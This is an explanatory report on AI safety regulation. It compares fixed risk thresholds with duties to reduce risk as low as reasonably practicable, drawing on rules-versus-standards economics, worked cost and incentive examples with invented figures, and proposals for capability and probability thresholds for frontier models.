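# Rules versus standards in AI safety law: fixed risk thresholds or a duty to do what is reasonably practicable

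## Rules, standards and the two ways of writing an AI safety duty

A legislature can write a duty to take care in two ways. It can write a *rule*, which sets out what the duty requires before anyone acts, or a *standard*, which states an aim and leaves a court or regulator to work out, usually afterwards, what that aim required in each case.

Lawyers often explain the difference with speed limits. A law against driving faster than 70 miles per hour on a motorway is a rule. The driver can read the limit off a sign, and a camera can establish a breach. A law that tells people to drive "at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Whether 65 was reasonable depends on the fog, the traffic and the state of the brakes, and nobody has an authoritative answer until a court gives one. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a real example from Montana, which used a reasonableness standard for speeding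 from 1995 to 1998.

Governments now face the same choice for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each form. Its rule requires a developer to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Its standard, which the paper calls a "principle", is that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". The rule is easier to check, because a regulator has to find out whether the evaluation took place rather than judge whether everything the developer did was enough. But a developer could comply with the rule by running a weak evaluation. The paper also gives a stricter version of the rule that specifies the test protocol.

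### When, how detailed, and by whom

Arguments about rules and standards are often about three different things: when someone fixes the content of the law, how detailed that content is, and who fixes it.

The legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards solely by when the law's content is decided. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of a government that wants to keep poisons out of the water supply. The government can publish a list of substances that nobody may release, which is a rule. It can also forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and let an adjudicator decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous, which is a standard. The policy is the same in both cases, and adjudicators might eventually arrive at the same list, but a factory manager can read the list beforehand only under the rule.

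Whether a law is a rule or a standard is a separate choice from how detailed it is. One speed limit for every road in a country is a rule, and so is an elaborate scheme of permitted routes for lorries with dangerous cargo. Kaplow disputes the common assumption that standards draw finer distinctions than rules because a judge applying a standard may consider anything relevant. He points out that judges and juries have limited time. Nobody commissions a stack of expert studies for an ordinary negligence case over a modest sum, whereas tax codes and many safety regulations draw far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what tax or what precautions were appropriate. In AI law, a testing code with separate limits for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities could run to hundreds of pages and still be a rule, while a jury applying a standard could find in one line that a release was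 unreasonable.

The third choice is who writes the detailed requirements. In the pure forms that Schuett and colleagues define, policymakers write the rules, while regulated firms interpret the principles and decide for themselves how to comply. That arrangement is common but not necessary, since a legislature can enact a vague duty and a regulator can then issue precise rules under it. Below the regulator, bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write technical standards, which despite their name often work more like rules. In the European Union, a firm that follows the technical standards of an officially appointed body is presumed to have complied with the law itself. Developers also publish their own safety policies, which list the model capabilities at which they will add safeguards. Such a threshold is set in advance, as a rule is, but the company can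 change it before its next release.

A government can enforce a rule or a standard after the event, through fines or liability, or before it, by requiring a licence or a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator who uses a safety case to decide whether a particular model is safe enough is applying a standard, but does so before release. Kaplow mostly considers courts ruling on past conduct, and he says that the analysis needs changing where the adjudicator rules on future conduct, as in licensing. That exception matters a good deal for AI, since many proposals rely on review before release.

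Few real laws are purely rules or purely standards. A statute can list some hazardous substances, or give criteria for deciding which substances are hazardous. The practical difference depends on how much guidance people have before they act, so even a bare standard works much like a rule if people can predict how officials will apply it. Kaplow gives the example of a government study of dangerous substances. If everyone knows that the court will rely on the study, it gives people almost as much guidance as a published list would, whatever the wording of the statute.

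A single body of law can also mix rules and standards, so Schuett and colleagues recommend deciding separately how specific each requirement should be. The right level of detail may increase or decrease over time. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants but moved towards broader principles from the 1990s, because the requirements had been burdensome and had not prevented serious accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island.

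### A fixed threshold or a duty to do what is reasonably practicable

The choice in AI safety law is mostly between one rule and one standard. The rule is a *fixed risk threshold*, which forbids or requires something once risk, or a measurable proxy for it, reaches a stated level. The standard is a *reasonable-practicability duty*, which requires a developer to keep reducing risk until the burden of a further step would far outweigh the safety gained.

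A legislator who wants a threshold must first decide what to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the three main options. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is easy to count, and developers can forecast it early. But it is only indirectly related to harm, and Koessler and colleagues call it a "very imperfect proxy". A model's capabilities are more directly related to harm, and a threshold might be set at the point where a model can give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Capability is still a proxy, though, because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it and how well prepared society is.

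The remaining option is to set the limit on the harm itself, by its likelihood and severity. Other industries do this. In American aviation the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit on how far a model may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They leave both the amount and the permitted increase as letters, X and Y. The choice of metric therefore involves an awkward exchange: the nearer the measurement comes to what the public cares about, the less reliably anyone can make it. (Koessler and colleagues reserve the phrase "risk threshold" for limits on harm itself; "fixed risk threshold" covers all three.)

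Crossing a threshold can trigger a ban, or it can instead require the developer to add safeguards, run deeper tests, or notify its board or the regulator. The threshold is still a rule as long as the law states both the trigger and the consequence in advance.

A reasonable-practicability duty contains no such number. It comes from British workplace law, where it is known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, a short guide that Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote for its staff, describes weighing a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it, in a way that favours safety. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a firm adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, the firm must adopt the measure unless it can show *gross disproportion*, meaning that the cost far exceeds the benefit,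 a test that British courts laid down in 1949. In HSE's deliberately extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. HSE gives no formula for the cases in between.

A fixed threshold and a duty to do what is reasonably practicable can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. If a model scores just below a capability threshold and its developer could reduce the remaining risk with a cheap output filter, the threshold doesn't require the filter, but the duty does because the reduction in risk far outweighs the cost. If a model is well above the threshold and its developer has already installed every practicable safeguard, a threshold that works as a ban still blocks its release. The duty alone may permit release, unless withholding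 the model counts as a practicable measure. This is one reason many industries set an upper limit on risk and require risks below it to be kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

Catastrophic risk makes the weighing harder. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, notes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the hazard would appear to be infinite. The paper offers ALARP as a way round this problem, but it is not obvious that ALARP works here. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to avoiding it, and the duty would demand every conceivable precaution. Someone still has to give the catastrophe a finite weight, or agree on another way to reason about it, before the cost of a precaution can be compared with the risk.

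### Who the law covers and what is safe enough

Some AI laws use a number as a *coverage threshold*, which determines which developers or models the law applies to, not how safe they must be. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. Exceeding the threshold is legal, and staying below it does not show that a model is safe. A law with a coverage threshold can still impose a standard, as a traffic law would if it required drivers of lorries above a certain weight to travel at a reasonable speed.

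Public debate often confuses risk thresholds with other kinds of threshold, and inconsistent use of the term adds to the confusion. OpenAI has used "risk thresholds" to mean limits on capability, and other writers have used it for the boundaries between the AI Act's risk categories. Koessler and colleagues record both usages and point out that neither sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. They advise that compute should serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve scrutiny, and should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

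The confusion matters because the same objection can be serious against one kind of number and minor against the other. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists several ways to make a model more capable without using more compute, including better data and new model architectures. This would be a nearly fatal defect in a law that treated every model below some compute figure as safe enough, since dangerous models would pass. It is a smaller problem for a coverage threshold, because the decision about safety is made elsewhere. The threshold will miss some models and catch some harmless ones, and legislators will need to revise the figure.

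### Four yardsticks

This report compares the two forms on four criteria. The first, *clarity in advance*, is how confidently a developer can tell, before training or releasing a model, what the law requires. Companies value this for planning, but it also affects safety. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules versus Standards* that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can easily work out how it applies to what they plan to do.

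*Compliance cost* is the cost to the developer of meeting the duty, including legal advice, testing, safeguards and delay. Clear rules do not always keep this cost low. Schuett and colleagues observe that a long list of very technical requirements can take a lot of work to check off, while some broad principles are easy to follow.

*Adjudication cost* is what a court, regulator or auditor spends on deciding whether the developer met the duty. Standards tend to cost more to adjudicate, because someone must examine the circumstances of each case.

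*Resistance to evasion* is how hard it is for a developer to comply with the law on paper while leaving the danger in place. Schuett and colleagues warn that rules can encourage developers to tick boxes and look for loopholes. Vague principles have a different weakness: a company willing to take large risks may interpret them loosely and do too little. A rule or standard that does well on one criterion can do badly on another. For example, a safety limit on training compute would be clear and easy to adjudicate, but a developer could get under it by training more efficiently.

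AI is hard to regulate with either rules or standards. The technology changes so fast that there is no stable scientific consensus on how to manage its risks, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, Koessler and colleagues judged estimates of those risks "still highly unreliable". Only a few companies make the decisions that matter most, so courts would have few cases in which to work out what a standard means. The worst harms are rare and potentially so large that nobody would want to learn the right rule from accidents.

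## The economics of choosing between a rule and a standard

Working out what a safety duty requires in practice costs money. Economists who study rules and standards mostly ask whether it is cheaper to do this work once, before anyone acts, or separately for each case. Their answer depends heavily on how many cases there will be, and there are few in frontier AI.

### Paying once or paying every time

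Kaplow's 1992 article compares rules and standards at three stages: when lawmakers write the law, when people decide how to act, and when a court or agency applies it. To write a rule that lists the poisons banned from the water supply, officials have to study every candidate beforehand, including chemicals that no factory will ever discharge. A legislature that forbids the release of "hazardous substances" skips that research, so the standard is cheaper to write. A factory manager deciding what to do with a by-product can look it up under the rule, but under the standard has to predict what a court would think of it, and may need a toxicologist and a lawyer to help. If the matter reaches court, a judge applying the rule has to find out only what the factory released, while one applying the standard must also decide whether it was hazardous.

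Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, calls the public costs of rules front-loaded and those of standards back-loaded. The research behind a rule is a single expense, so its cost per decision falls each time the rule is applied. Under a standard, managers and judges repeat the research each time the same facts come up. Rules therefore become more economical relative to standards as the regulated conduct becomes more common. A rule is worth writing for a chemical that a thousand factories discharge every week, but probably not for one that a single laboratory might spill once in a generation.

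Whether a law is a rule or a standard can also change what people do, depending on who finds out what it requires. The law professor Eric Posner summarizes Kaplow's model of this in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*. If nobody will find out under either form, the legislature need only compare the cost of drafting a rule with the expected cost of court cases under a standard. If everybody will take advice under either form, it must also count the lawyers' fees. Rules do best where people would look up a rule but would not pay anyone to interpret a standard, because then only the rule leads them to take the right precautions.

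Frontier developers will take legal advice whether the law is a rule or a standard, so the argument that some people would remain ignorant of a standard applies less to them than to motorists. A weaker version of the argument still applies, because even expensive advice about a vague duty may be wrong if no court has yet interpreted it.

Heavy spending on advice and testing does not show that a law is too complicated. Kaplow points out that low spending may only mean that hardly anyone has learned the law's details, so lawmakers wasted their effort writing them. When spending is high, many people may face a real choice between harmful and harmless versions of the same activity and be paying to find out which is which.

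### Before Kaplow

Kaplow acknowledges that several of these points were already in print. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, had compared rules and standards by their effects on legal costs and behaviour. They also thought that law would become more precise over the long run, as society and technology grew more complex. Johnston (1991), in *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process*, disputes this, observing that American law had replaced clear rules in many fields with tests of "reasonableness" or "foreseeability". In Johnston's model, the law swings back and forth between the two forms without settling. If that is right, a legislature that enacts a vague AI duty cannot assume that the courts will eventually turn it into rules.

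Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) distinguishes three things people mean when they call a law precise. A law is *transparent* if everyone takes its words to mean the same thing, *accessible* if people can apply it without much effort, and *congruent* if following it produces the results the lawmaker wanted. Diver compares three versions of a law on when airline pilots must stop flying. A ban on flying after one's sixtieth birthday is perfectly transparent, but it grounds many fit pilots and may let some unfit ones keep flying. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems closer to the law's purpose, but people will disagree about whom it covers. Tables combining age, hours flown, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements might sort pilots accurately, but they would be laborious to use.

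Fixing one version tends to introduce the faults of another. Diver considers adding a list of factors, such as age, alertness and experience, to the "unreasonable risk" version. He concludes that the list makes the law little more transparent unless the law also states how much each factor counts. The same would be true of an AI statute that imposed a duty of "reasonable care" and listed matters to consider.

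### The comparison as a formula

The cost account fits on one line:

*total cost = drafting cost + number of decisions × (cost of learning the duty + chance of adjudication × cost of adjudication + loss from ill-fitting content)*

A "decision" is any act that the law covers, such as the release of a model. The last term covers two kinds of mistake. An over-inclusive law forbids harmless conduct and loses the benefits of that conduct, while an under-inclusive law allows harmful conduct. Diver's qualities also affect the formula, since an accessible law is easy to learn, a transparent one leaves less to argue about in court, and a congruent one keeps the last term small.

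The figures in this example are invented.

| $ million | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, once | 20 | 2 |
| Learning the duty, per decision | 0.1 | 1 |
| Adjudication, per case | 1 | 10 |
| Expected adjudication, per decision (5% chance of a case) | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Learning plus expected adjudication, per decision | 0.15 | 1.5 |

The rule costs $18 million more to draft and saves $1.35 million on every decision, so it breaks even after about 13 decisions. If the rule fits the facts worse than the standard does, and the poor fit costs $1 million per decision, the saving shrinks to $0.35 million and the rule breaks even after about 51 decisions. If the poor fit costs $1.35 million or more per decision, the rule never breaks even.

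A standard can also cause losses from poor fit, because developers may misjudge what a vague duty requires and courts may misapply it. If those mistakes cost $0.5 million more per decision than the rule's rigidity does, the rule breaks even after about ten decisions.

With twenty major releases a year (also an invented figure), 13 decisions would take about eight months and 51 would take two and a half years. A legislature that has to rewrite the rule sooner than that pays for drafting again before it has recovered the cost of the first draft. Korobkin makes a similar point about safety devices. A rule that excuses manufacturers from fitting an expensive device becomes wrong if the price falls enough, whereas a duty to fit whatever devices are worth their cost stays right.

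The comparison depends heavily on the chance of adjudication. A 5 per cent chance might be reasonable for a duty that courts enforce after the event, when most decisions never lead to a case. If a regulator has to approve every release, the chance is 100 per cent. Each decision then costs $1.1 million under the rule and $11 million under the standard, and the rule has paid for itself by the second release. The real gap would be narrower, since a review should cost less than a trial, and a developer that will get the regulator's answer has less reason to pay lawyers to predict it. Even so, a regulator that applies a standard to every model needs either a cheap method of review or a standard that fits much better than any rule would.

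Precedent should make a standard cheaper to apply as courts decide more cases. Korobkin imagines a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. Once a court has held that an apartment without heating is uninhabitable, and later courts treat that decision as binding, part of the standard has become a rule that landlords can look up. But if each decision has a 5 per cent chance of being adjudicated, 51 decisions would produce only two or three judgments, which is not many for a technology that changes with every release.

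The public pays for drafting, developers pay to learn what the duty requires, and both pay for adjudication. A legislature that considers only its own budget will therefore compare the $20 million cost of drafting the rule with the $2 million cost of drafting the standard, and may enact the standard even where the rule would cost society less.

Rules may save less on adjudication than they seem to. In *Problems with Rules* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that rigid rules can lead to hidden discretion, because officials who find a rule too harsh quietly decline to enforce it. These officials are still judging each case, but without giving reasons. Korobkin goes further, arguing that a rule enforced only rarely or at random has in effect become a standard. The same might happen to a release ban if the government waived it whenever an important company exceeded the risk threshold.

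Eric Posner's more basic objection is that no legislature has the numbers it would need to choose between a rule and a standard. These include the cost of legal advice, the cost of enforcement and the probability of accidents among people who know the law and people who do not. The legislature could hold hearings to find out, but then it would have to decide whether the hearings were worth their cost, whether that question deserved a study, and so on without end. If the hearings did supply all the numbers, the legislature would know enough to write a good rule and would have no reason to leave the work to a court. Posner adds that real legislatures and courts do not make these calculations and mostly copy earlier law.

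This is a good reason not to expect a precise answer from the formula. Posner agrees that economic models can usefully draw attention to the right variables even when nobody can measure them exactly, but he thinks this defence may fail for the choice between rules and standards. The formula may still be useful in reverse. Officials can roughly estimate what it costs to draft a code or try a case, even if they have little idea how well a threshold would fit the risk. They can then ask how bad the fit would have to be before the rule stopped being worthwhile, which is easier than estimating how bad it is.

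### What vagueness does to care

Besides being expensive, a vague duty changes how much care people take, sometimes in an unexpected direction. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper from the economics bureau of the US Federal Trade Commission, models a firm that has to choose its level of risk before it knows where a court will draw the line. In one example, the firm is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The firm pays for all the harm it causes if it turns out to be over the line, and nothing otherwise.

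Write *x* for the riskiness of the firm's conduct, *B(x)* for the firm's benefit from it and *L(x)* for the losses that others can expect. The socially best level, *x\**, is the point at which a little more risk would add as much to others' losses as to the firm's benefit. A firm that knows the court will draw the line exactly there chooses *x\**. When the firm is unsure, let *F(x)* be the probability that the line falls below *x*, which makes the firm liable. Its expected gain is *B(x) − F(x)L(x)*, and at *x\** the gain from taking slightly more risk is

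*[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*)*

where the dash marks a rate of change. If the result is positive, the firm takes more risk than is best, and if it is negative, less. The part before the minus sign reflects the chance of getting away with it: the firm may never pay for the extra harm, so it is tempted to be careless. The part after the minus sign pulls the other way, because each reduction in risk also makes it less likely that the firm will be liable for anything at all.

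Some invented figures show how the balance depends on how vague the standard is. Suppose that at the best level of risk, the expected loss to others is $100 million, and that reducing the risk by one more unit would cost the firm $10 million and save others $10 million. The court is equally likely to draw the line anywhere in a band centred on that level, so a firm at that level has an even chance of being liable.

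If the band is five units wide, the one-unit cut lowers the chance of liability by 20 percentage points, which is worth $20 million to the firm. It also reduces what the firm would owe if liable by $10 million, which is worth another $5 million at even odds. The firm spends $10 million to gain about $25 million, so it takes too much care. If the band is 40 units wide, the same cut lowers the chance of liability by only 2.5 points. The total gain is about $7.5 million, less than the cut costs, so the firm takes too little care. With these figures, the firm switches from too much care to too little at a band 20 units wide.

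The penalty matters as much as the vagueness. Some courts hold a firm liable only for the extra harm its breach caused. A slight breach then costs the firm almost nothing, so it has no reason to stay well within the legal limit. Calfee and Craswell show that under this arrangement uncertainty can only lead to too little care. With a fixed fine, the right fine is the extra harm from one more unit of risk divided by the resulting rise in the chance of punishment. In the example, that is $50 million for the narrow band and $400 million for the wide one. A very vague duty backed by a modest fixed fine is therefore likely to achieve little.

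A new AI safety duty with no precedents would probably start with a wide band of uncertainty, which risks too little care. Official guidance could narrow the band, perhaps just enough to lead to too much care instead. Where the harm could be catastrophic, many people would prefer too much care to too little.

Firms dislike vague law even when it hardly affects their conduct. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain that a small change in a firm's precautions costs it very little, because the firm was already close to its best choice, whereas a greater chance of being penalised by the regulator reduces its profits directly. They are not surprised that large, well-advised corporations lobby for clearer law and will accept less favourable rules to get it. An AI company may therefore ask for a clear threshold without hoping for a lax one.

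Calfee and Craswell assume that the firm judges the odds correctly. Korobkin thinks people misjudge them predictably, because they read ambiguous information in their own favour. In one set of experiments, participants who read the same facts about a lawsuit thought the facts favoured whichever side they were playing. A developer under a vague duty may sincerely believe that its existing safeguards are reasonable. This bias makes developers more likely to take too little care than the formula implies, and makes litigation more likely because both sides expect to win.

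Judges are also subject to hindsight bias. People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so courts may find conduct unreasonable that looked sensible at the time. Under a standard, the two biases together could produce careless developers and harsh judgments that the companies did not expect.

Some standards are easier to interpret than others. Korobkin contrasts two laws on dumping industrial waste in a landfill near houses. One permits it where it is reasonable, so the manufacturer has to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives. The other permits it where it is normal in the trade, which any manufacturer already knows. A duty to follow good industry practice might be just as easy for AI developers to interpret, but there are so few of them that each would have a large influence on what counts as good practice.

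### When only the developer knows the cost

Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, study what happens when firms can influence a standard in this way. Kaplow's comparison assumes that everyone can find out what precautions cost, but in the 2014 paper's model each firm knows its own costs and the regulator does not. The regulator knows how much a precaution would benefit everyone else and must impose the same requirement on every firm. The paper's main example is the amount of capital that banks must hold.

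Suppose, again with invented figures, that a precaution brings the public $10 million of safety and costs a firm either $4 million or $20 million. A regulator writing a rule has to rely on what it already believes. It should require the precaution if it thinks the chance that the cost is low is above 62.5 per cent, where the expected cost equals the benefit. A regulator using a standard can tell firms to take due care, learn something about their costs from what they do, and settle the requirement afterwards. But some firms will guess wrong, and either waste money by doing too much or have to add the precaution later, usually at greater expense.

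Standards look better than rules when the regulator starts out very uncertain and late changes are cheap. They also look better when there are many small firms, since none of them can affect the requirement by its own conduct.

Under a standard, a single large firm can avoid a worthwhile precaution by leaving it out until it becomes too expensive to require. If a precaution with a benefit of $10 million would cost $4 million at the outset but $11 million to add later, the firm can leave it out and wait. By the time the regulator settles the requirement, the cost exceeds the benefit, so a regulator that weighs the two will not require the precaution. The public loses a net gain of $6 million that a rule announced at the start would have secured. Kotowski and colleagues accept that a standard may still be worthwhile against a large firm, because the regulator may learn enough to justify tolerating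 this manoeuvring. They also assume that a regulator who has announced a rule will enforce it even when a firm defies it, but a government that would back down over a standard might well back down over a rule.

Frontier AI is closer to the case of one large firm than to that of many small ones. The cost of a late change depends on the precaution. A developer can add an output filter to a finished model fairly easily, but one that failed to remove dangerous material from the training data may have to train the model again. The economic model of Kotowski and colleagues therefore gives lawmakers more reason to prefer rules for precautions that developers must build in early than for those they can add late.

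A reasonable-practicability duty is also less exposed to this tactic than the standard in their model. Under the British test of gross disproportion, a developer would still have to make a change that cost $11 million and brought $10 million in benefits. To escape the duty, it would have to let the cost of late changes rise much higher. A court might also refuse to count costs that the developer brought on itself by waiting.

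### What the models assume

Kaplow's argument from frequency suits conduct that many people repeat in much the same form. Frontier releases are few, and each model differs from the last. Having few releases favours a standard in one respect, because the cost of drafting a rule would be spread over fewer decisions. But it also means fewer precedents to make the standard clearer, so the small number of developers is not enough to show that AI law should consist of standards.

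The cost account also assumes that lawmakers can write well-fitting rules if they spend enough on research. Toxicologists can test a chemical before it goes on a list. For AI, where Koessler and colleagues found risk estimates to be highly unreliable, a bigger drafting budget might produce a longer rule but not a more accurate one. The same ignorance affects standards, because a court or regulator deciding later has an advantage only if useful evidence has emerged in the meantime and before the harm occurs.

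The high stakes in AI are a further difficulty. Korobkin observes that poor fit does little damage when the conduct a rule wrongly forbids has little value, or the conduct it wrongly permits does little harm. A ban on leaving any rubbish in a park is over-inclusive, since some rubbish would rot harmlessly, but picnickers lose almost nothing by taking it home. A powerful AI model might be very valuable or very dangerous, so wrongly forbidding or permitting its release could cause large losses. In the worked example, the rule was no longer worthwhile once its poor fit cost $1.35 million per decision. If the worst outcome is a $10 billion disaster, raising the chance of disaster by about one in 7,400 per release is enough to reach that cost. Nobody can currently estimate AI risk that finely, and the savings on lawyers and hearings, which the formula measures best, could easily be trivial compared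 with the cost of poor fit.

The incentive calculations depend on firms being able to pay. Calfee and Craswell's cautious firm takes more care than the law requires because it would bear the whole loss if it were found to have fallen short. Kotowski and colleagues note that a firm liable for a massive harm would be unable to pay, which is why they set lawsuits aside and consider direct regulation. A developer that would go bankrupt long before compensating the victims has less to fear from the last billion dollars of damage than one that could pay in full.

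Kotowski and colleagues also assume that the regulator knows how much each precaution is worth to the public, which AI regulators do not. A regulator may learn what safeguards cost by watching developers and still not know how much danger those safeguards remove. Developers often know more about that too, because they run the tests. A company that expected its test results to determine its future obligations would have a reason to test less, or to choose tests its model was likely to pass.

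## The case for fixed risk thresholds

Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, and they gain the most from a finding that a model is safe. Supporters of fixed thresholds therefore want the law to set the maximum acceptable risk before anyone has a finished model to argue about. They also like that developers can plan around fixed thresholds and outsiders can check whether they are met, but their main worry is commercial pressure.

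By the time a company decides whether to release a model, it has already paid to train it, and a competitor may be about to launch something similar. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies in this position have strong incentives to conclude that whatever risk they have estimated is acceptable. A limit set beforehand prevents this, but a company that cannot change the limit has more reason to produce a low estimate.

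Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, applies the same worry to safety cases. The essay, published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers a scheme in which a company must halt development if it cannot persuade outside auditors that its model is safe. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would probably carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Loose criteria would also make it easier for auditors to favour one company over another.

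The companies' record gives this argument some support. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group that campaigns for federal AI law, says that each of the three leading developers has since retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* concludes that developers cannot write the rules that bind them. But many of those commitments were themselves thresholds, so the record is better evidence that companies should not write their own requirements than that the law should prefer rules to standards.

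Fixed thresholds make planning easier, both for developers and for others. A developer can forecast the compute for a training run months ahead, and if the law ties extra security to a stated capability, the developer can install that security while the model is still in training. Westover fears that if companies promise only to stop once the situation is dangerous, the halt will surprise everyone and leave too little time to negotiate with other countries. Such a promise is also hard for rivals to believe, whereas a company that has visibly stopped at a fixed threshold gives others some reason to do the same.

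### What a developer would have to show

A developer applies a compute threshold by adding up the operations in its training run and comparing the total with the figure in the law, as companies already do for the EU's coverage threshold. The developer doesn't have to show anything about how dangerous the model is.

A capability threshold requires the developer to produce test results. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a sequence that keeps the cost of testing down. The developer first runs a benchmark, a standard set of questions. If the score suggests that the model has dangerous knowledge, specialists spend much longer trying to get harmful help from it. In an "uplift" study, researchers measure how much better people do at a hazardous task with the model than other people do with only an internet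 search engine.

The Berkeley researchers want thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion. To be that specific, a law would have to name the capability, the testing method and the score. Companies' own thresholds have often been vaguer. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, found that Anthropic had not yet specified which capabilities would put a model in the fourth of its safety levels. Elon Musk's xAI had named its tests but not the scores that would trigger a given response. Without a score, somebody has to decide afterwards what counts as crossing the threshold, which makes it work more like a standard.

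A limit on the probability of harm is the most demanding of the three. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is an established example. At that rate, a fleet that flew ten million hours a year would suffer such a failure about once a century. Manufacturers cannot wait that long to find out whether they meet the limit, so they have to estimate the failure rate from how often components fail and how they might fail together.

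A risk threshold means little without a unit. Aviation measures risk per flight-hour, while Britain's nuclear regulator measures it per plant-year. The nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies, but point out that a biological weapon can take several years to develop and so might fall outside that period. They also propose that the law specify which causal chains count. It might include attacks by people who misuse a model and exclude harm to workers whom the model displaces.

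Cyberattacks, like many of the harms, already happen without AI, so the sensible limit is on the increase that a model causes. Koessler and colleagues want regulators to express that limit in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Regulators must also decide how to divide the total limit among types of risk. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. The authorities later replaced them with a single limit of one in 10,000 for all three, which is about the same overall. If a law set separate limits for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, regulators would need to add them up in the same way, or the combined limits could allow more danger than anyone meant to accept.

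### Where to draw the line

Koessler and colleagues propose first setting a limit on the risk of harm, then using it to derive a limit on capabilities that a laboratory can test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator allows a model to add no more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. If intelligence agencies expect ten groups a year to attempt one with the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most one in 100,000. Experts then judge what test score would indicate that much help, and that score becomes the capability threshold.

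This method is consistent across fields because a regulator can use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas capability thresholds chosen separately may allow far more danger in one field than in the other. Companies also remain free to find cheaper or better safeguards, since the law limits the risk, not how they reduce it. But the regulator has to examine each company's estimate, which takes expertise and gives up much of the easy checking that makes rules appealing. To make estimates harder to manipulate, Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors examine different stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it.

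They want a probability limit to inform decisions and help set capability thresholds while risk estimates remain unreliable. They don't propose that it should decide anything automatically. Their paper makes a good argument for writing limits down in advance, but it doesn't argue for an automatic ban.

Other industries don't supply an obvious number to copy either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of regulators' limits for accidents killing 1,000 people. The acceptable yearly probability ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000.

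Because of uncertainty, the Berkeley researchers ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They would set the limit where a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, by which they mean only more than detectable, before the increase becomes severe. They note that Anthropic defined its red line for weapons capabilities by human-level expertise, and they suggest a limit well below that, perhaps halfway, especially for models whose weights anyone can download. Some of their thresholds would also disregard a model's safeguards, because users can bypass most of them or remove them with further training.

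The verdict on a model can depend on how the law treats statistical uncertainty. A law might set the threshold at a ten-point rise in the percentage of novices who complete a hazardous laboratory task, and a study might find a rise of six points, with a confidence interval from one to eleven. The model would pass if the threshold applied to the average, but fail if it applied to the upper end of the interval, which is one option the Berkeley researchers offer. The developer would then have to run a larger study. Using the upper end therefore gives companies a reason to test more, which partly answers the worry that thresholds reward them for avoiding tests.

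The Berkeley researchers are also wary of measuring each model against those already on the market. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5 per cent over the previous one, the total rises by about 63 per cent, although no single step looks large. They present their work as a template, however, and leave the actual red lines to policymakers and developers.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, are mainly concerned with who decides how much risk is acceptable. They discuss Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed the everyday risks that people normally accept, about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that representatives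 of the public decide how much to accept.

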